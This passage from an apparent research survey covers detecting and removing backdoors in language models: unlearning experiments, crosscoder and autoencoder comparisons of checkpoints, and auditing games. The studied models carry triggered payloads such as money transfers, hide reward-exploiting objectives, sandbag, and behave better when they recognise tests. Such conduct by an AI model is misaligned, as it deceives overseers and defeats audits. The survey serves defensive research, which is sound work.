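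A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the recognition phrase, which is the same for all triggers of a type, so installing B changes what the model does after writing that phrase. A real attacker has no reason to make a model reveal its trigger, so this pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

The count of 56 erasures is an upper limit even for behaviour, because some were covert reroutes, in which the phrase had disappeared but A's trigger still set off B's payload. A model can also represent a trigger without writing about it, so "erased" here does not mean that fine-tuning deleted a feature.

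How A was taught may affect whether it survives. The experimenters reinstalled five backdoors that had persisted strongly, this time using example transcripts from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing B erased four of the five. However, the experimenters chose these five because they had survived, so some would probably have done worse on any second attempt.

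### Unlearning the second backdoor

Unlearning B then removed A in most of the remaining cases. A's payload rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that trained the model to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that trained it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the task. In many of these runs, B had already weakened or rerouted A before unlearning began, so the success rate could be lower for the backdoors that are hardest to remove.

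With the second kind of example, the tested models still announced B's trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload. The experimenters had trained them to do this. The result shows that a model can recognize a trigger without carrying out its payload, but not that clean fine-tuning tends to have this effect.

Backdoors that an attacker installs together are harder to displace. In models with two to four of them, installing a new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also ended up working less than 5% of the time. Unlearning the IP-address trigger helped least. In one model, a French-language backdoor that transferred money still worked 100% of the time afterward.

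Both stages of this procedure train the model on how to respond to a trigger, with the same kind of system prompt and the same tools. Ordinary clean fine-tuning uses data without triggers, which provide little training signal to change the backdoor. Half the data for installing B were also ordinary transcripts, and the experiments do not separate their effect from that of B. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how often clean fine-tuning erases a backdoor.

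### Traces of the trigger in intermediate layers

Huang and colleagues also examined one model with the J-lens, which uses an average estimate of each layer's effect on the final layer to list the words that an activation promotes. The original backdoor transferred money when the user's IP address was in a certain range. Before cleaning, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 at the start of the answer. After cleaning, the model answered the same prompt normally and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but trigger-related words remained among the top ten at some intermediate layers.

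The evidence that the cleaned model still recognised the trigger is only illustrative. It covers one backdoor at one token position. More importantly, trigger-related words were also prominent in the backdoored model when the IP address was harmless, until the final layer turned it towards a normal answer. These words may only show that training had made them likely at that point in the text. Comparing the cleaned model's activations on triggering and harmless addresses would test this. The experimenters also estimated the lens from 64 to 160 examples of backdoor and decontamination data, whereas the original J-lens used roughly 1,000 pretraining texts. This difference may favour words related to the trigger. They also did not remove the traces to see whether anything depended on them.

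### Removal that spreads between backdoors

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) test more cleanly whether removing one backdoor affects others. They put backdoors of eight kinds into Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models. Each trigger is a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads are a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and text entirely in upper or lower case. To remove one backdoor, they continued training on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the original text.

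They also ran the control most relevant to clean fine-tuning, which was the same training without triggers. It had no effect on the attack success rates, although its 20 training steps covered about 84 million tokens. The removal runs used the same amount of text, with a trigger in about 200 samples, and suppressed the targeted backdoor. The trigger therefore made the difference in these models, though a longer run or a higher learning rate might have erased the backdoors without it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) cites a similar finding by Luong and Chen that ordinary clean fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors from LoRA adapters.

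Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also stopped the switch to French, while removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. In Gaperon 8B, where the language backdoors date from pretraining, removing one language backdoor also removed the other.

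To explain this, Bouger and colleagues measure how far each attention head and MLP moves during a removal. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average distance between component $\ell$'s activations before and after removal $i$, on prompts that contain the trigger of interest. They compare two removals by their Cross Activation Shift Distance:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right| .$$

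Removals that moved components by about the same amounts as directly removing the French backdoor usually suppressed the other backdoor too. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences in how much they move each component. For example, if the direct removal moves two components by 0.6 and 0.2, a removal that moves them by 0.5 and 0.2 has a distance of 0.1 from it, and one that moves them by 0 and 0.1 has a distance of 0.7. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 in Gaperon 8B.

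This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. A removal that stops the French output must change the model's activations on the French trigger, while one that doesn't stop it can leave them almost unchanged, so some correlation would appear however the model stored its backdoors. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals can have a distance of zero even if they move every component in opposite directions. In a small test of eight pairs of backdoors, Huang and colleagues found that overlap between the neurons each backdoor changed most did not predict whether B erased A. The overlap averaged 72% where B erased A and 74% where A persisted.

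Bouger and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the model may simply learn to ignore strings of three strange words, because all their triggers look alike. The IP-address result fits this explanation, since an address in a system prompt looks very different from a request in French. Removing an unknown backdoor by unlearning a known one therefore depends on the two being similar, which a defender cannot check.

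### Benign retraining of a misaligned model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, is the best source for a comparison of features before and after fine-tuning in a large production model. It studies emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of training. The model misbehaves without a trigger, so this is not a backdoor. Wang and colleagues applied one fixed sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, fires in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting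 it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

The fine-tuning had strengthened a feature that already existed, so a successful cleaning would return it to its earlier level rather than delete it. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of cleaning on a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 small training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. But at the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that training in the original domain reverses more of the damage, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread.

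Clean fine-tuning is probably less effective against a backdoor than these results suggest. Examples of good answers directly correct a misaligned model, which answers ordinary questions badly, but a backdoored model already answers those questions well. There is also some doubt about the speed of the recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), other models also seemed to recover almost immediately, but this depended largely on a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the experimenters equalised the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

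Wang and colleagues also found that when only 5% of the training data were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. A feature can therefore reveal a change that a behavioural test misses. This is useful for checking a cleaned model, where the equivalent would be a trigger feature that remains active after the attack success rate has fallen to zero.

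### How quickly the behaviour comes back

If clean training only suppresses a behaviour, a little retraining on it should restore it faster than a fresh model could learn it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this for emergent misalignment. After benign fine-tuning had realigned the models, they became misaligned again within a few steps of renewed bad training, and faster if the original bad training had lasted longer.

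Fu and Gao ran such a test on backdoors in LoRA adapters. Their defence edits the adapter without training the model, removing the direction in which each module's output changes most when the trigger is present. In a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, this reduced the attack success rate from 60% to zero on 240 test prompts. They then merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained that on five poisoned examples. The table shows the results for three of their models on 12 test prompts.

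| Model before relearning | Attack success after one pass | After two passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, main trigger direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Original model | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Original model trained on ordinary examples | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

The comparison with the original model is essential because that model also learned the backdoor completely in two passes. If Fu and Gao had measured only after the second pass, they would have found no difference between a model with a suppressed backdoor and one that had never had a backdoor.

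The third row shows that ordinary training alone makes a backdoor harder to learn. A cleaned model might therefore relearn the backdoor no faster than the original model even if much of the backdoor remains. The fair comparison is with a model that was trained on the same clean data but never had the backdoor.

Relearning tests also miss small remnants. Fu and Gao removed trigger directions step by step and measured how much of the adapter's response to the trigger remained. With 28% left, one pass of relearning restored the payload on 75% of the prompts. With 17% left it did so on one prompt in twelve, and with 12% left on none. Slow relearning is therefore good evidence against a large remnant, but little evidence against one below about an eighth of the original strength.

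### Clean training changes unrelated features

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many features unrelated to its subject, so it is hard to attribute a change in the cleaned model to the removal of the backdoor. In Chopra's fixed-dictionary comparison of Gemma 3 1B, such changes appeared quickly. The table gives the similarity between the fine-tuned and original models' feature strengths at layer 22.

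| Task | After 400 examples | After 1,200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.740 | 0.637 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.707 |

More than half of each decline came in the first 400 examples. At layer 7, similarity stayed at 0.87 or higher for all three tasks. A comparison at a late layer would therefore show many more incidental changes, although the backdoor may also be more visible there.

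Chopra reports that 40% of the features disrupted after training on logical inference were features for computer code, although that training involves no code. This was only four features out of ten, because the analysis looked at the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. The same limit weakens the finding that safety training mainly affects early layers. That finding rests on 30 features at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22, which only means that three directions counted as unusual at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The broader point still holds because the similarities in the table cover all features.

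### Crosscoders over three checkpoints

Crosscoders have been trained on three checkpoints of a model at once, though nobody seems to have used this method to study the cleaning of a backdoor. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained one on Pythia 1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They used checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, so each feature has three decoder vectors, one per checkpoint.

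They wanted to know when each feature mattered for grammar, for instance for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For a sentence $x$ with one correct and one wrong continuation, they define

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the increase in $m$ when they set the feature to zero. They estimate it from gradients, which is faster than ablating thousands of features one by one. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is the checkpoint's share of the total:

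$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c'}|}.$$

A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the three checkpoints, so it became important late in training. A feature for compound nouns in scientific writing had shares of 0, 1 and 0, so it mattered only at the middle checkpoint. A feature for the letters "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it almost stopped mattering and later mattered again. A backdoor feature that cleaning suppressed and later training revived would show the same pattern as the "man" feature.

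An investigator could adapt the metric to a backdoor by replacing the correct continuation with the first token of the payload and the wrong one with the first token of a normal answer. If a feature's effects on triggered prompts were 0.1 in the starting model, 4.0 in the backdoored model and 0.9 in the cleaned model, its shares of the total would be 0.02, 0.80 and 0.18. The investigator could tell from the last share that the feature still influenced the payload's probability in the cleaned model, even if that model never produced the payload.

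The shares ignore the sign of the effect, so a feature that promotes the payload in the backdoored model and opposes it in the cleaned one looks shared. They also don't reflect its size, so effects of 0.001 in every model give the same shares as effects of 4. Complete Shrinkage can make a feature's measured effect zero, as it can with ablation.

### Reading each checkpoint separately

RelIE still relies on the crosscoder's single strength for each feature, so it can't track a change in what the feature fires on. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, by Yu, Ye, Wang and Zou, offers a partial solution called the swap readout. They trained crosscoders on a student model before distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. To read one version of the student, they put its activation $h$ into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. Before the sparsity rule, feature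 $i$ then has the value

$$\left(e_i^{\text{before}}+e_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot h+e_i^{\text{teacher}}\cdot h^{\text{teacher}}+c_i .$$

Switching from one version of the student to the other changes only $h$, so any change in the feature comes from the student. Filling one student input and leaving the other empty works badly because the two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. Training therefore fixes the sum of the two encoder vectors, which is all the swap readout uses, but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value.

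With this method, Yu and colleagues found no feature that the student had gained or lost in three distillation settings. The firing rates of at least 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%. In one setting, the largest changes were in features for words that steer a chain of reasoning, such as "Wait", whose feature fired 35% less often after distillation.

They also tested whether such small changes matter. Some students do better if they first train on the teacher's own answers. Adding the feature changes from this warm-up to a student that had skipped it raised its accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%. Subtracting them from a student that had done the warm-up lowered its accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%. Neither effect appeared when they assigned the same changes to the wrong features. So training can affect behaviour without creating or deleting any features, and an investigator who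 counted only deleted features would miss this effect.

Clean fine-tuning may sometimes delete backdoor features despite this result. The test for gained and lost features required at least ten activations in three million tokens of ordinary text, where a trigger feature would hardly ever fire.

For a backdoor, the investigator could put each checkpoint's activation in turn into all three of the crosscoder's inputs. This could fail if the crosscoder learned to detect the trigger by contrast, for example with an encoder weight of +1 for the backdoored model and −1 for the starting model along the same direction. The two weights cancel when both inputs are identical, so the feature appears inactive in every checkpoint. The investigator should therefore confirm that this method detects the feature in the backdoored model before interpreting its absence from the cleaned one.

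### A three-checkpoint test

These methods could be combined in a test that needs four models: the starting, backdoored and cleaned checkpoints, and a control. The control is the starting model after the same clean fine-tuning, with the same examples in the same order. It shows how the clean data would have changed each feature if there had been no backdoor.

The experimenters would train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the three checkpoints, using text that includes triggered prompts, and apply the swap readout to all four models. They would choose the backdoor features by comparing only the starting and backdoored models, then measure those features on new prompts. Otherwise, features that happened to look strong in the backdoored model would tend to look weaker in the cleaned one by chance alone.

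For each feature, let $T$ be its average strength on triggered prompts minus its average strength on the same prompts without the trigger. The share of the backdoor's change that survives cleaning is then

$$r=\frac{T_{\text{cleaned}}-T_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{backdoored}}-T_{\text{starting}}} .$$

A value near 1 means the poisoned training's effect on the feature is intact, and a value near 0 means it is gone. The table gives four invented examples.

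| Feature | Starting | Backdoored | Cleaned | Control | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is present | 0.2 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| A special instruction applies | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Agree with the user | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Check the facts | 0.0 | −6.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The third row shows why the control matters. Clean training alone reduced this feature's response from 5.0 to 3.0. The cleaned model's response is 4.0, and a quarter of the backdoor's effect remains. Comparing that response only with the starting model's 5.0 would wrongly suggest that cleaning had more than undone the effect. In the fourth row, the backdoor had silenced an ordinary feature whenever the trigger was present, and cleaning almost restored the feature's response.

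The value of $r$ does not settle the verdict by itself, because it covers only the response to the trigger. The experimenters would also need to know where else each feature fires and what it does:

| Verdict | Feature readings | Ablation or steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | $r$ is near 0 and the old direction fires on nothing else | Adding the old direction produces the payload no more often than in the control |
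| Kept | $r$ is near 1 and the feature fires on the same inputs as before | Removing it reduces the payload's probability, if later layers still respond to it |
| Repurposed | The feature fires on inputs that activate it in neither the backdoored model nor the control, or writes in a new direction | It affects some other behaviour |

The intervention is necessary because a feature that detects a trigger may not control the payload, as Antoun and colleagues showed with the Latin triggers. If a feature is kept but no longer affects behavior, the model would resemble Huang and colleagues' agents that announced the trigger and then did nothing harmful.

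The experimenters would then run a relearning check, training the cleaned model and the control on the same few poisoned examples. They would record the loss and attack success rate after every step, since the difference may vanish quickly. They could repeat this with a new trigger and the old payload. If the cleaned model learned the old pairing faster than the control but the new one at the same speed, something specific to the old trigger must have survived. If it learned both faster, the cleaned model would more likely have kept something that makes the payload easier to relearn.

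### Evidence outside the dictionary

Even if every feature in the dictionary seemed to have been deleted, the backdoor could survive in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits activations into a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, and trains detectors on each to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder, and differences in the documents' length or vocabulary did not explain this. Information about what a model learned in fine-tuning can therefore be weaker in the features than in the error, though this does not show that backdoors survive there, because recognising a familiar document is different from responding to a trigger.

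A behaviour can also return along directions outside the tracked features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that normally cause emergent misalignment, while preventing the training from using a chosen set of features at layer 20. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with more training. Replacing the whole layer-20 activation with the original model's during generation removed it again, so the returning behaviour still passed through that layer, but apparently along directions outside the chosen set. Finding and blocking more of the features involved kept misalignment lower. Because this training continued on bad data, it favours rerouting more strongly than clean fine-tuning would.

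A direction in the reconstruction error that separates triggered from untriggered prompts is evidence of a backdoor only if the probe that finds it does clearly better on the cleaned model than on the control. The trigger is part of the text, so a probe might succeed on any model given that text, including the starting model.

On a triggered prompt, a more direct test would replace the cleaned model's activation at the crosscoder's layer with the backdoored model's, and do the same in the control. If the payload returned only in the cleaned model, its later layers would still respond to the backdoor's signal. The experimenters could then split the difference between the backdoored and cleaned models' activations into the part the dictionary reconstructs and the remaining error, and add each separately to the cleaned model's activation. If the error alone restored the payload, those later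 layers would be responding to something the dictionary has no feature for.

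## Audits of models with hidden objectives and of released models

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and conceals. It may affect answers about omelettes, population figures and voting without any particular phrase triggering it, so an auditor cannot compare a feature's activity with and without a trigger, as experimenters can with a planted sleeper agent. The auditor has to work out what the objective is before asking which features represent it or whether later training removed them.

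### A model trained to exploit its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in reward models. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited the other five. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of scoring well, because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. The researchers also trained the model never to reveal this aim.

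The five held-out errors would also be useful for testing a cleaned model. A developer who trained away the 47 known behaviours one by one might leave the underlying objective intact. If the model still exploited the other five errors, the training would have removed the known behaviours but not the objective behind them.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After exploring freely, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, the only one without access to the training data, failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward-model errors and could then read the list of behaviours or ask the model for it.

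The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher prompted the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of them fired most strongly on training documents about reward-model errors. An ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same sentence found the documents equally well, so the feature may not have revealed hidden knowledge.

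The SAE had a clearer advantage over searching the training data when the search started from a symptom. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Because these SAE analyses examined only one model, they could show that a feature contributed to the chocolate in the omelette, but not whether training had created that feature or repurposed an existing one.

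### One feature looked up in two models

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages. They trained it on the synthetic documents, then on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the errors than the other, and finally on pairs that taught it to resist interrogation. The last two stages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In 100 automated interrogations per stage, the interrogator could extract the objective after the first two stages but almost never after the third.

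They then applied a public SAE for the original Llama, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked its features by activation at the start of the assistant's replies and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, fires where the model exploits an error, for instance by adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging the user to vote. It also fires on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama, it fires mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning.

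This looks like a repurposed feature, but Sheshadri and colleagues examined it on different text in the two models, using exploited errors for the trained model and general chat logs for the original Llama. A feature for technical writing might also fire on decimal places and population figures in the original. Running both models on the same transcripts would show how much of the feature's activity comes from the text alone. The researchers do not report ablating or steering the feature, and they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

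### When concealment features appear

*When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, by the independent researcher James Hoffend, directly compares the three training stages. It builds on Hoffend's earlier analysis of 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, in which one response conceals the objective and the other confesses it. Hoffend ran the final model over both responses, averaged the activations over each response and passed the averages to the public SAE. Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing responses after correction for the number of features tested.

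In one of two useful controls, the concealment features showed no difference on another dataset that contrasts exploiting an error with not exploiting it. In the other, Hoffend ran the original Llama on the same responses to measure how much of a difference comes from their wording.

The follow-up tracked three of the 43 features and a fourth, 57634, whose difference had not survived that correction. The table shows values for the original model and the three training stages. Each value is the feature's average activation on concealing responses minus its average on confessing ones.

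| Feature | Original Llama | After documents | After exploitation training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, emerge only with adversarial training. This is true among the three trained checkpoints, but the original Llama already showed a difference for feature 53054. Training on the documents removed that difference, and adversarial training restored it at twice its original size. Only feature 6725's response was nearly absent until adversarial training. Researchers who leave the starting model out of a comparison can therefore mistake the return of an old feature for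 the creation of a new one.

A more serious problem is that the 3,573 pairs come from the data that taught the model to conceal its objective. The final checkpoint had trained on these responses and the two earlier ones had not, so some of the change may reflect familiarity with the examples. A fairer test would use new prompts with responses the model had never seen.

Averaging the activations before applying the SAE is also questionable, because the SAE was trained on single-token activations and a feature that fires strongly on one word can vanish in the average. Hoffend used statistical tests for independent samples although the responses were paired, and did not steer or ablate any feature. The results are a reasonable lead for further work on this model, but they are too weak to establish that adversarial training generally creates concealment features or that any of these features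 controls concealment.

Hoffend also tested whether the model complies more readily with preferences attributed to reward models. In 2,250 responses, the model appeared to follow the stated preference 80.0% of the time when the prompt attributed it to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. These rates give no sign that attributing a preference to reward models increases compliance, but the measure was crude. For example, it counted any response with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. The test also had no condition without a stated preference, so the model may have given some of the apparently compliant responses anyway.

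### Differences between released models

In an Anthropic Fellows programme project, Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to look for differences between released models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into different tokens, so they matched stretches of text and used the activation at the end of each stretch. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations and gave it 131,072 features, including 6,554 reserved for each model.

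They first checked that the shared features matched up the two models' representations. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' decoder vectors for Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined vector made it similarly sycophantic.

The reserved features included several with recognisable effects on behaviour:

- A feature in Qwen controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered when the experimenters suppressed the feature, and it produced propaganda when they amplified it. The DeepSeek model has a similar feature.
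- Amplifying a feature in Llama produces claims of American superiority. Suppressing it has no notable effect, so there is no evidence that Llama's normal answers depend on it.
- A feature in GPT-OSS controls refusals on copyright grounds. With the feature suppressed, the model attempted to write out song lyrics, mostly inventing them. With it amplified, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

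The experimenters steered both models with each of the first two features on 30 prompts and had a language model rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. In five training runs that varied the random seed or the number of reserved features, the Communist Party feature in Qwen appeared every time and the American one four times. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three runs. A single run that finds no feature for a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

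The copyright feature is the best example of a blind discovery because the experimenters did not know about this difference in advance. Earlier research had led them to expect the political differences.

Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, warns that one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. Suppose five of 6,554 candidates belong to a backdoor, and a first screening catches 90% of the backdoor features and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The screening would flag about 131 unrelated features along with four or five backdoor features, and researchers would have to test them all.

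The screening could also miss a trigger. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model describe each feature, then selected the descriptions that sounded concerning. This method easily catches a feature for propaganda, but a feature that fires on "Quartz ledger:" would probably get a harmless description such as "accounting terms", so nobody would steer with it.

There is less reason to expect this design to work on a backdoored model and its cleaned version. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are matching sets of supposedly model-specific features. Anthropic's earlier work had found them too. Kassem and colleagues likewise say that the design isolates large, stable differences between independently trained models, whereas their Delta-Crosscoder is meant to find the subtle shifts that fine-tuning causes.

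### Evaluation awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has also compared checkpoints of its own models before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, often remarked during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. This would resemble the sleeper agent that writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, except that nobody deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

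For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained one SAE on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and applied it to an early snapshot and the final model. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity were stable across snapshots, which makes it less likely that it misdescribed the later model. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on each set of prompts. The table shows the ranks of four features, with a dash where a feature was not in the top ten. "Honeypots" are invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

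| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – | – |

For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the features could not be responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. On ordinary chat, the largest changes were in features for conversation formatting, and on pretraining documents the features barely changed. The rise was therefore fairly specific to the safety tests. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the model may have learned to recognise this style of scenario in particular.

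To test whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model remarked on the test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made the remarks less frequent, and suppressing some led to misbehaviour on at most 8–9% of prompts. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour.

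This is good evidence that recognising a test accounts for some of the model's good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the value of model diffing, because only four of the 14 directions came from comparing snapshots. Four others came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that called the scenario fictional and another that called it real. The random features were also a fair control only for the SAE features, because the researchers gave both the same length but scaled the contrast directions separately.

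They also compared models by their output scores alone. If $\ell^{\text{new}}$ and $\ell^{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the new and old models give to each possible next token, logit diff amplification samples from

$$\ell^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(\ell^{\text{new}}-\ell^{\text{old}}\right).$$

A positive $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever changed between the models. It made the model more often mention being tested, and do so earlier in its answers, so comparing outputs alone also revealed the change.

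Some features became less active over post-training, including one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better alignment. But lower average activation does not show that training deleted the feature, which could still fire at full strength on other prompts. The researchers found no deception features among those that changed, but they caution that this does not rule deception out.

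Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5. On blackmail scenarios, a feature for narrative storytelling had the second-largest increase. The model may increasingly treat these scenarios as stories, but Anthropic calls the significance of such trends unclear. It did not test an intervention on this feature as part of the comparison. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

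### Blind searches with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the true differences for a released model. Researchers can confirm a feature they have found by steering with it, but they can't count the ones they missed. An auditing game avoids this problem because the people who prepared the model know what they changed, while the auditors do not.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions covered 14 hidden behaviours, each taught in two ways and combined with two ways of training the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, another model generated varied openings for the target model to continue, and the rate rose to 58.0%,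 while SAEs provided little benefit.

This result is discouraging for SAEs as a general auditing tool, but it does not test model diffing, because all the tools examined the target model alone. The SAE tool listed features that were active on 50 generic questions, which might never activate a feature for a behaviour limited to certain contexts. A stronger investigator might have made better use of the same information, since some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use.

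The success of an audit also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Models trained on example conversations were much harder to audit. The model in Anthropic's original game was also first trained on documents, so it may have been easier to audit than one that learned its objective only from rewards.

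The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is closer to the backdoor problem because it involves conditional behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks under certain conditions. The auditors could use the models' outputs and internals and could train them further, but they could not reliably tell which models were underperforming.

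Comparing two models can help in a blind search even without features. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran an original and a fine-tuned model on ordinary web text, listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, and counted how often each token appeared on these lists. In models with injected biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. An auditor would probably identify fewer, because relevant words are harder to recognise without the list of biases. The method did better than the Activation Difference Lens when the fine-tuning data included up to twice as much unrelated text. It depends on the hidden behaviour leaving a trace on ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove that trace through training.

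The audits add evidence that planted sleeper agents cannot provide. The Claude comparisons covered the full variety of a production model's training, and researchers found the copyright feature without looking for it. But neither Anthropic's original game nor AuditBench scored a feature-level comparison of two checkpoints, and the comparisons of released models had no known hidden behaviours to check the results against. We therefore don't know how often such a comparison would find a hidden behaviour or wrongly clear a model.

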